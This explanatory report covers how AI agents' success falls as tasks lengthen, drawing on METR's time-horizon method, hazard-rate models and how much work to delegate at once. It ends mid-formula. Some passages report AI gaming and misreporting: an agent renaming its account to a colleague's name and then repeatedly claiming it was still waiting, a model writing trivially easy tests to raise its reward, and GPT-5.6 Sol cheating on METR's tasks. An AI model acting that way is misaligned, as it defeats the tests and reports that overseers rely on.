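# How AI agents' reliability falls as tasks get longer, and how much work can be handed to them

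## Handing work to an AI agent in pieces

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, without a person directing each one. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, puts the most weight on the tools, which let an agent run code, call other software or send messages to other agents. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug reads files, edits some of them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again, perhaps dozens of times, before it returns the changed program to the programmer.

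A person with a long job has to decide how much of it to hand to an agent at once. Suppose an engineer wants to move a company's customer records into a new database, which would take a skilled person about two working days. The engineer can write a single set of instructions, let the agent work and check the result when it stops. Or the engineer can ask for a list of the fields in the old database and read it, then ask for a conversion program and try it on a hundred records, and only then let the agent convert the rest. Each part that the engineer hands over and checks is a *piece* of the job, and its instructions are a *brief*. The *delegation size* is the length of the piece between one human check and the next. It is two days if the agent does the whole migration without a check, and an hour or two if the engineer splits it up.

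These lengths are in *human time*, the time a skilled person would need for the work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the capabilities of AI systems, made this the usual yardstick in March 2025 with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's researchers timed people with the right expertise on a set of software and reasoning tasks and compared those times with the agents' *success rate*, the share of attempts at tasks of a given length that an agent completes correctly. The best models of the day succeeded almost every time on tasks that take a person under four minutes, and less than a tenth of the time on tasks of more than about four hours. Those results are long out of date, but the method is still in use. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the method is attractive because every task has a human time, so one scale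 can hold a two-second question and a day of programming. The scale is rough, though, and the same commentary cites models that failed at some ten-minute tasks but managed others that take a person hours.

The time a task takes a person is also quite different from the agent's running time. In early 2026 the median turn in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds from start to stop, and only one in a thousand ran longer than about 42 minutes. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours, a length METR calls the model's time horizon. These figures are compatible because an agent may do hours of human work in minutes.

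### Small pieces and large pieces

Handing over work in small pieces keeps the engineer in charge of the plan. If the agent has misread what a field means, the engineer finds out after an hour's worth of work, before any other work depends on the mistake. But the engineer has to write a brief and check the result for every piece, and at some point that effort outweighs the benefit of delegating. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, that this overhead makes it better for a person to do short, predictable, unimportant tasks directly. They also describe human expertise as a bottleneck, because reading long records of an agent's reasoning and switching between jobs makes a checker worse at finding errors.

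Large pieces save most of that effort. One brief covers two days of work, and the engineer can do something else in the meantime. But an error can then grow for longer before anybody sees it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, copy it and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and waited. For 81 more turns it reported that it was still waiting, until the run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name. A person who checked after the first twenty or so actions would probably have seen what was wrong.

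Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The original error came at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The sample includes only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents catch their own mistakes. The delay matters when choosing how much work to delegate at once, because a problem that appears late can have an early cause, and a check at the end may leave most of the work to redo.

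Users of coding agents tend to do most of the planning themselves and leave most of the execution to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions by the agent, or about 16 where the agent made more than 80% of the planning decisions. Each prompt led to about 12 actions when the user was an expert in the subject and about five when the user was a novice. These figures come from a model's reading of the transcripts and describe one company's customers.

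People also check an agent's work differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's autonomy study, newer users let Claude Code act without approving each action themselves in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They had moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in, so it is hard to tell from the product's settings how much work they hand over at a time.

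### How small errors add up

Simple arithmetic explains why the length of a piece matters so much. Suppose a task takes *N* steps, each step fails with probability ε, and the result is right only if every step is right. If the failures are independent, the chance of success is

(1 − ε)^*N*, which is never more than e^(−ε*N*).

The proof in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) only involves multiplying the chances of getting through each step and then taking logarithms. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time. At 99.9%, that rises to 90%.

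| Steps in the task | 99% per step | 99.9% per step | 99.99% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

The chance of success stays about the same along the table's diagonals, because cutting the error rate per step tenfold allows ten times as many steps. The product ε*N* is the average number of errors in a run. An agent that averages one error per run still finishes without any about 37% of the time. An agent with a 1% error rate per step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error.

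Splitting a long job into pieces reduces how much work has to be redone after an error. If an engineer cuts a 100-step job into ten pieces of ten steps, and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, each piece comes back right about 90% of the time, and a wrong piece means redoing ten steps instead of a hundred. The agent is no better at any single step, but an error in one piece doesn't carry into the next if the engineer catches it.

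The formula assumes that failures are independent and that agents never correct earlier mistakes. Real agents break both assumptions, since some steps are much harder than others and agents can repair code after seeing a failed test. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) compared the formula with what agents do. In this benchmark, agents complete jobs by sending requests to artificial software services, with the same small tasks given both singly and in chains of up to 20. Across 19 models, agents passed 93% of the single tasks and 74% of the 20-task chains, or 61% if the chains that no model solved are counted. The pass rate on the long chains was still 33 percentage points above the product of the single-task rates.

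Some of that gap may come from how Wan and colleagues built the chains. They deliberately made the links between tasks sparse, and successful runs on the 20-task chains needed a median of only 14 calls, so an agent could evidently reach the goal without doing every task. Among the chains that at least one model solved, most failures also came at the very end, with 77% of failing runs bringing the system to the correct final state and going wrong only in delivering the answer.

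So the formula is a baseline, and real agents may do better or worse than it predicts. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, treats independent errors as a useful null model that nobody has confirmed, and warns against taking comfort from that. Its evidence points instead to some runs going well and others derailing badly, with no reliable way yet to predict which. For someone delegating work, that may be worse than a steady error rate, because a record of good results gives less warning of a bad one.

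### The safety argument for short pieces

Safety is another reason to keep pieces short. AI safety researchers have argued for years that people should do the planning and give AI systems tasks with clear limits on scope and time. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, written before language-model agents existed, Drexler (2019) described a future of many AI services, each delivering a bounded result with bounded resources and time. He argued that a system optimised for such tasks does not need the open-ended goals that would make it useful for the system to gather resources or protect itself from being switched off.

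Drexler expected competition to push people into giving AI systems control of fast, tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares. He argued that people lose little by keeping strategic decisions for themselves, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less, and a system that can make an excellent decision can also offer a person several excellent options. This depends on the person being able to judge the options. A manager who approves an agent's plan without understanding it still has the authority to reject it but has lost most of the control. Drexler himself feared that competition between developers would lead to systems whose advice is appealing rather than sound.

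*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) makes the same concern precise for reward hacking, in which an AI system in training earns a high score in a way its designers would not want. Some hacks take several steps, each of which looks harmless. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for the outcome of the whole sequence, taught it to write tests that were trivially easy to pass. Its measured reward went up, but its code did poorly on a separate set of good tests.

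MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacking by training the model on one step at a time. The reward for an action is the immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the rest of the job, and later outcomes don't affect it. Models that Farquhar and colleagues trained this way earned less measured reward and wrote better code. The overseer had to predict an action's usefulness without seeing how the task turned out. In an experiment on loan decisions, the hacking returned when the researchers replaced this judgement with the result of letting a second, fixed model finish the task.

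MONA does not prevent hacks that fit inside one step, so Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to shrink the step to the largest unit they can evaluate accurately. The advice concerns training, but extending it to an engineer who hands out work is a natural inference, because an engineer who cannot judge a piece cannot reliably check it. A system trained with MONA also will not learn good strategies that its overseers fail to understand. Farquhar and colleagues thought this drawback too great for the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited, and proposed the method for much more capable ones.

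### What an agent can do, and what a person can leave unchecked

Discussions of how much work agents can take on often don't distinguish between what an agent can do at least sometimes, what it does reliably, and what a person can safely leave unchecked. An agent that succeeds on 80% of independent attempts at a task will almost certainly succeed at least once in five tries, but it will succeed in all five only 33% of the time. Wan and colleagues found that 19 models scored within seven percentage points of one another when a task counted as solved if a model passed it at least once in five attempts, but the scores spread over 44 points when all five attempts had to succeed.

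How much of an agent's work a person can leave unchecked depends on its reliability, the harm a mistake would do, and whether anybody would notice the mistake. An engineer might let an agent with an 80% success rate draft conversion code all afternoon, since the tests will expose most faults, but refuse to let an agent with a 99% success rate delete the old database. Tomašev and colleagues list verifiability and reversibility among the features of a task that should decide how to delegate it. They propose that if the result of a piece is too costly or too subjective to verify, the piece should be split again until somebody can verify it. Restoring the agent's own state to the point before an error often does not undo the damage. Wang and colleagues judged that it would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs, and in the Alex Turner run it would have left the colleague's name on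 the wrong account.

Anthropic calls the gap between METR's five hours and the much shorter turns in Claude Code a "deployment overhang", meaning that people give agents less autonomy than the models could handle. Habit probably explains part of the gap. But five hours is the task length at which the model fails half the time, on test tasks where failure harms nobody. People who won't check the result before using it have good reason to hand over much less.

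## How success is measured against task length

METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 is a point on a curve that METR fitted to the agent's passes and failures on a fixed set of test tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the current version of METR's March 2025 paper, describes the procedure for getting from the tasks to the curve. METR has since added tasks but kept the procedure.

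### From tasks to a curve

Kwa and colleagues first collected 170 tasks that a program can score. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a programmer between one and thirty seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97, nearly all from a collection called HCAST, take between a minute and 30 hours. The last seven are machine-learning research problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench, rated at eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run about thirty times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor.

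According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task has to be a coherent unit of work that can't be trivially split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour maths problems therefore count as a thousand one-hour tasks, not one thousand-hour task. By the same reasoning, cleaning up ten thousand unrelated customer records is a short task repeated many times, even if it takes days, while debugging a system in which each fix exposes another problem is a long task.

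The researchers then timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average and made over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, with bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow person than the ordinary mean is. These people had never seen the project before, so METR describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Somebody who already knew the code would probably need less time.

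Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on every task and recorded each run as a pass or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, they set the pass mark to match human performance. On RE-Bench, for instance, an agent passes if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

The last step is a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of human time, which gives a smooth curve falling from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. The predicted success rate on a task of human time *t* is

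S(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

An agent's 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which its success rate is one half. For a task of length *t*, the odds of failure, meaning the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding, are (*t*/*h*)^β, where β is the steepness of the curve. Doubling the length of a task therefore multiplies those odds by 2^β. METR finds the values of *h* and β that make each agent's observed results most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

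The time horizon at success rate *p* is the task length *t* at which S(*t*) = *p*, so it equals *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β). At 80%, this is *h*/4^(1/β).

To estimate uncertainty, the researchers repeat the fit 10,000 times on randomly redrawn task families, tasks and runs. The 95% interval covers the middle 95% of the results. It shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks are in the set, but it doesn't account for errors in the human times.

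A 50% success rate at a given length can combine tasks that an agent passes consistently with tasks that it fails consistently. METR looked at the results of GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon. GPT-5 passed about a third of them every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

The choice of a logistic curve also has no theory behind it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a set of mathematical programming problems, calls the curve a convenient form that describes the data without explaining how agents fail. The paper also tested a curve in which success decays exponentially with human time, as it would if the chance of failing were the same in every minute. This curve ranked the models in much the same order and gave roughly similar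 horizons.

### The gap between 50% and 80%

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reports horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR first published. A fourfold gap corresponds to a β of 1, and a sixfold gap to about 0.77. The table applies the formula to two agents with a one-hour horizon.

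| Human time of the task | Success rate, β = 1 | Success rate, β = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 86% | 80% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 74% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 63% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 37% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 26% |

Two agents with the same horizon can differ in how useful they are. The one whose success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer does better on tasks longer than the horizon, but worse on the shorter ones that a person would be more inclined to hand over.

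The two horizons are also less independent than they look. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR (2026) explains that a curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot fit its top and bottom separately. If an agent improves on the hardest tasks but not on the easy ones, the fitted curve flattens, and the agent's 80% horizon can fall. METR would prefer a more flexible curve but had too few tasks to fit one.

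There is too little data to measure horizons at higher success rates. Kwa and colleagues could not confidently measure a 95% horizon with 170 tasks. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. That number is plausible, because an agent that fails one task in a hundred still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 without a failure. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and METR would have to put every agent's 99% horizon at zero. The formula still produces a 99% horizon, but only by extending the curve into a range where nobody has checked it.

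### Too few long tasks

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged suite of 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 that were confusing, easy to cheat on or badly scored, and revised another 53. Much of the work went into longer tasks, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. *How to game the METR plot* had pointed out that the first suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range where the best agents of 2025 had their horizons.

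The estimated horizons of individual agents moved a good deal when METR changed the tasks. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR had also changed the software that runs the tests, but it attributes most of the movement to the new tasks and to chance. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose only from 289 minutes to 320, and its interval narrowed from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729.

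Even in the new suite, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26. The human times are therefore least reliable at the lengths that matter most for current agents.

The intervals widen as agents approach the longest tasks in the suite. METR places an agent's horizon between the tasks it passes and the tasks it fails, so when an agent passes most of the longest ones, there are too few failures to set a firm upper limit. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval of five to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to something like eight hours or 20.

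METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 with an estimate of "at least 16 hours" and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite. The upper end of the interval mostly reflects how little METR could test, but the lower end is still useful for deciding how much work to hand over, because it doesn't depend on tasks the suite lacks.

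Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. Lee calculates that at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month off. METR has since published an update, which came out in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite.

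### When an agent cheats

The method also assumes that a pass means the agent did the work. That assumption failed badly in June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR looks for cheating with language models and keyword searches, and several people then review the flagged runs. METR (2026) reported detecting cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any public model it had run in the same basic test software.

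METR's usual rule is to count such runs as failures. R&D World reports that this rule put the model's 50% horizon at about 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes put it at more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement of what the model can do.

These figures come from the same runs, yet the largest, more than 270 hours, is about 24 times the smallest. It is also at least nine times as long as the longest task in the suite, so it is an extrapolation from the fitted curve. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that discarding the suspect runs meant losing data from some of the most informative tasks. The remaining data gave little information about where the model starts to fail, which is why the interval became so wide.

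Of the three figures, 11.3 hours is the most relevant to someone handing over work, because a program that passes its tests through a loophole still isn't a working program. As a measure of ability, 11.3 hours may be too low, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to complete the task without it. Both readings assume that METR's reviewers caught the cheating, and if they missed some, 11.3 hours is too high.

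### How much depends on the fit

METR has also found faults in its own curve-fitting. Until March 2026, its regression included a penalty on steep curves, a common way to keep estimates stable. The penalty made every curve a little too flat and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest agents. Correcting it lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In a note later that month, METR (2026) tested how much other reasonable choices would change the estimates, mainly using Claude Opus 4.6, the agent whose horizon was then closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

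Results on very short tasks strongly affect the estimates for long ones. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on a task of a few seconds, yet agents occasionally fail such tasks. The fitting procedure penalises confident wrong predictions heavily, so these few failures flatten the whole curve. The flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length and 80% at a shorter one. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

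METR also tried other curves, including some that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and some that assume no particular shape. For recent models, these lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every agent best predicted results on tasks that METR had held out of the fit, which suggests the differences in β between agents are partly noise.

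The choice of tasks made a comparable difference. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The horizons of most other models changed by 5 to 10%. Almost all of the drop for Opus 4.6 came from the RE-Bench problems, including one that it passed on every run and Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

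METR concludes that reasonable changes to the analysis generally leave the horizons inside their published intervals, and that the selection of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. This supports the rough size of the estimates, but staying inside the interval is a weak test when the best agent's interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. Most of the changes lower the 50% horizon and many raise the 80% horizon, so the real gap between the two is probably smaller than the published curves imply. METR's standard fit gives Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon, whereas the gap in 2025 was four- to sixfold. In the experiment with the short tasks, the gap for Opus 4.6 shrinks to less than fivefold.

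### Whether human time tracks difficulty

A time horizon is only meaningful if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this with results from 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. They applied item response theory, a statistical method used in many school examinations, to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability together from the pattern of successes and failures. Then they looked at how a task's difficulty for agents changes with the time it takes people.

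Over most of the range, task difficulty rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs, as METR's formula assumes, but it barely rises between about two and 30 minutes. A slight improvement can therefore take an agent from passing three-minute tasks to passing 30-minute ones. Going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones is also a tenfold increase in length, but it takes a much larger improvement.

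Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve shared by all models. Their horizons predicted tasks left out of the fit better than those from a version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from older models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and some of those estimates moved outside METR's published intervals. The straight line fits well at the horizons of the agents that people now consider for half a day's work, so the correction matters more for the history of the trend than for the current figures.

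Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth in METR's chart, and they find that human time predicts difficulty well across the software suite as a whole. *BRIDGE* (2026) supports this finding. Using METR's data and a similar statistical model, it found that the logarithm of human time accounts for 81% of the variation in difficulty. There can still be a flat stretch in the middle despite a strong overall fit. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason in advance to expect the straight line to continue past 30 hours, where the suite ends. A horizon of several weeks might be a small improvement over one of several days, or a very large one.

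### Errors in the human times

The human times are themselves noisy measurements. METR's March note estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four.

This noise probably inflates the highest horizons. Noise tends to exaggerate the most extreme measurements, so some of the longest tasks are likely to be shorter than their labels. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the data, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 38 minutes with all tasks and to 5 hours 20 minutes with private tasks only, which is close to the bottom of its published interval. With all tasks, the 80% horizon rose slightly to 1 hour 16 minutes, which reduced the ratio between the two horizons to six. METR warns against relying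 on these figures, since adding noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

Leaving out failed human attempts can make tasks look shorter than they are. In the first suite, only 286 of the 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, and METR ignores the rest when it estimates how long a task takes. If someone gave up after six hours, that is evidence that the task takes longer than six hours, at least for that person. METR left these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

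*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, put the failures back in, which raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Allowing for random error in the human times widened the intervals by only 14%, because independent errors on many tasks largely cancel out. Errors that affect every task in the same direction don't cancel, so if the people METR timed were all unusually fast or all unusually slow, by about as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that it relies on a small, biased sample of its peers. METR recruits mostly through its staff's professional networks.

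The doubling time of the best agents' horizon held up much better, changing by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. Multiplying all the human times by the same factor scales every horizon equally, so the growth from one model to the next stays the same. ErnestScribbler identifies one kind of error that could change the doubling time. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look too short relative to the short ones, which would distort the trend. Testing this requires data on who attempted which task, which ErnestScribbler has asked METR to provide.

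An engineer who uses these horizons to decide how much work to delegate adds another error of the same kind, because they usually haven't timed the work and have to guess its length. METR's researchers also had to guess the length of most of the longest tasks, and about one in five of their guesses was off by more than a factor of four.

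## What the shape of the decline implies for high reliability

A person who needs an agent to be right 95% or 99% of the time has to give it pieces of work much shorter than its 50% horizon. METR has too few tasks to measure how much shorter, so the estimate depends on which curve one assumes. Researchers have proposed several curves that nearly coincide around 50%, where METR has most of its information, but give task lengths that differ many times over at 99%. The curves also differ in whether an agent that has got through the first hour of a task is more likely, less likely or equally likely to fail in the second.

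### A constant chance of failing

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford took the simplest view, that the chance stays the same, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, published in May 2025. He borrowed from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the *hazard rate*, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If the hazard rate is the same in every minute of human time, each extra minute multiplies the chance of success by the same factor, and

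S(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *t* is the human time of the task and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon. Under this assumption the horizon is a *half-life*, like that of a radioactive substance. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate.

By the formula, the agent succeeds with probability *p* on tasks of length *h* × ln *p* / ln 0.5. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a 70th. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by roughly ten.

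This is the earlier formula for errors adding up over *N* steps, with minutes in place of steps. Ord argued that the model can hold even if a task doesn't break down into equal steps, as long as a 60-minute task is as hard as six ten-minute tasks in a row, or as one 20-minute task followed by forty one-minute tasks. The model also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't produce two days' work by doing it twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting each day's work right, it has only a 25% chance of getting both right.

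The evidence for a constant hazard rate was thin, as Ord acknowledged. He drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents, and they fitted better than METR's logistic curves for some agents and worse for others. His curves had one adjustable number instead of two, but he made no formal comparison. The model also implies that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, and METR had measured doubling times of 213 and 212 days respectively. But any curve that keeps its shape while agents improve implies the same, so the match gives little support to a constant hazard rate in particular.

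The people METR timed did not fit the model. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate predicts a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better than AI agents at correcting earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that METR's human data mix people of different ability. Even if each person had a constant hazard rate, the weaker people's success rates would fall faster, leaving mostly stronger people among the successes on long tasks, so the combined curve would fall more slowly than an exponential.

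### Evidence for a falling chance of failing

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) tested the constant hazard rate in a blog post, *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*. He fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, the usual next step up from the exponential in survival analysis. It has one more adjustable number, κ, and in the notation used here it is

S(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^κ).

When κ is 1, this is Ord's curve. When κ is above 1, the hazard rate rises as the task goes on, as it does for a car part that wears out. When κ is below 1, the hazard rate falls. Hamilton compares this to infant mortality, where someone who survives the dangerous early period can expect a long stretch of low risk.

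Every model's κ was below 1. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models and about 0.37 for the people in METR's data. More capable models failed at a much lower overall rate, but their κ was no closer to the human value. Hamilton inferred that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, while an agent keeps making random mistakes. He cautioned that he was estimating two correlated parameters from limited data, especially for older models that failed almost everything.

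Twelve days later, Ord changed his mind because, he wrote, κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have convinced him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* concludes that agents do better than Ord's half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. The shorter tasks matter more to somebody who wants reliable work. With κ at 0.6, where Ord saw most agents cluster, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon, instead of 1/70 under the half-life model.

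Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, so Ord expected its κ to be unusually low. He was puzzled that Hamilton's estimate was much like those for other agents, and put this down to noise in the data for any individual model.

Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic one on a standard measure of fit. Each fit seven models better, and a joint analysis of all the models slightly favoured the logistic. The two curves are almost identical in the middle of the range. Hamilton estimates that telling them apart where an agent fails about once in ten thousand tasks would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, and METR has 228. Ord leaned towards the Weibull curve because he found it more plausible in advance, but he called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

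METR's logistic curve also has a falling hazard rate when its steepness, β, is 1 or less. So under either curve, the hazard rate appears to fall for most agents.

### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

An agent's hazard rate can appear to fall even if it stays constant within every task. Suppose that at every length, half the tasks are hard for the agent and half are easy. Its hazard rate is constant in both groups, with a half-life of 30 minutes on the hard tasks and eight hours on the easy ones.

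The agent then completes about 58% of one-hour tasks, 45% of two-hour tasks, 36% of four-hour tasks and 32% of five-hour tasks. From these averages alone, the agent appears to have a 42% chance of failing in the first hour, and a 23% chance in the second and a 9% chance in the fifth if it gets that far. This apparent risk falls even though the agent has not become more careful, because by the fifth hour it has failed nearly all the hard tasks and its remaining successes are almost all on easy ones.

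Ord described this effect in a 2025 footnote, along with the version for people of mixed ability. In a November 2026 preprint, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao proves that any logistic curve with a β of 1 or less is exactly what METR would see if every task had a constant hazard rate and the tasks differed in the right way. Tasks with rising hazard rates could also produce the same curve if the differences between tasks were larger.

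Zhao's model separates the shape of the curve from the shape of the hazard rate within a task. The hazard rate falls during a task when its shape parameter, *w*, is below 1 and rises when *w* is above 1. Zhao shows that a logistic curve of steepness β is compatible with any *w* of at least β. A β of 0.8 therefore allows a hazard rate that falls (*w* = 0.8), stays constant (*w* = 1) or rises (*w* = 2). A larger test suite would not help to distinguish these cases if the agents attempted each task only once.

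This result can be applied to a model's published 50% and 80% horizons. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, β is below 1, and the curve is consistent with a hazard rate that falls, rises or stays constant. This is true of nine of the ten strongest models that Zhao examined in METR's enlarged suite. If the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, β is above 1, and the hazard rate must rise under Zhao's statistical model.

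Hamilton's low values of κ are open to the same objection. Zhao simulated an agent with a constant hazard rate on tasks of widely varying difficulty, and a Weibull curve fitted to the results gave a κ of 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that helped persuade Ord. The contrast between agents and people is equally doubtful, because the human data combine many people with different skills, while each agent is a single system.

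### What repeated runs add

METR ran each agent on the same task repeatedly, and these runs can help show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which the curve doesn't show. If they differ greatly, an agent should pass some of them every time and fail others every time, whereas if they are all about equally hard, its results on each task should be mixed.

Nguyen and Fithian counted how often all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome. If runs were independent and the success rate depended only on the agent and the time the task takes a human, about 60% of the sets of runs would have been unanimous. In METR's data, 83% were. Agents therefore tend to pass or fail the same tasks every time, as GPT-5 often did near its horizon, which limits how much a second attempt can help. For the same reason, ten runs on one task give much less information than one run on each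 of ten tasks, so Nguyen and Fithian gave less weight to tasks with many runs.

Zhao uses the same agreement to estimate *w*. Suppose a task has a constant hazard rate and the agent completes it with probability *p*. Two independent runs both succeed with probability *p*², and *p*² is also the chance that a single run would complete a task twice as long. This is true of every task, whether it is easy or hard for its length, so it remains true after averaging over all of them. More generally, in Zhao's model

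chance that *r* runs all succeed at length *t* = S(*r*^(1/*w*) × *t*).

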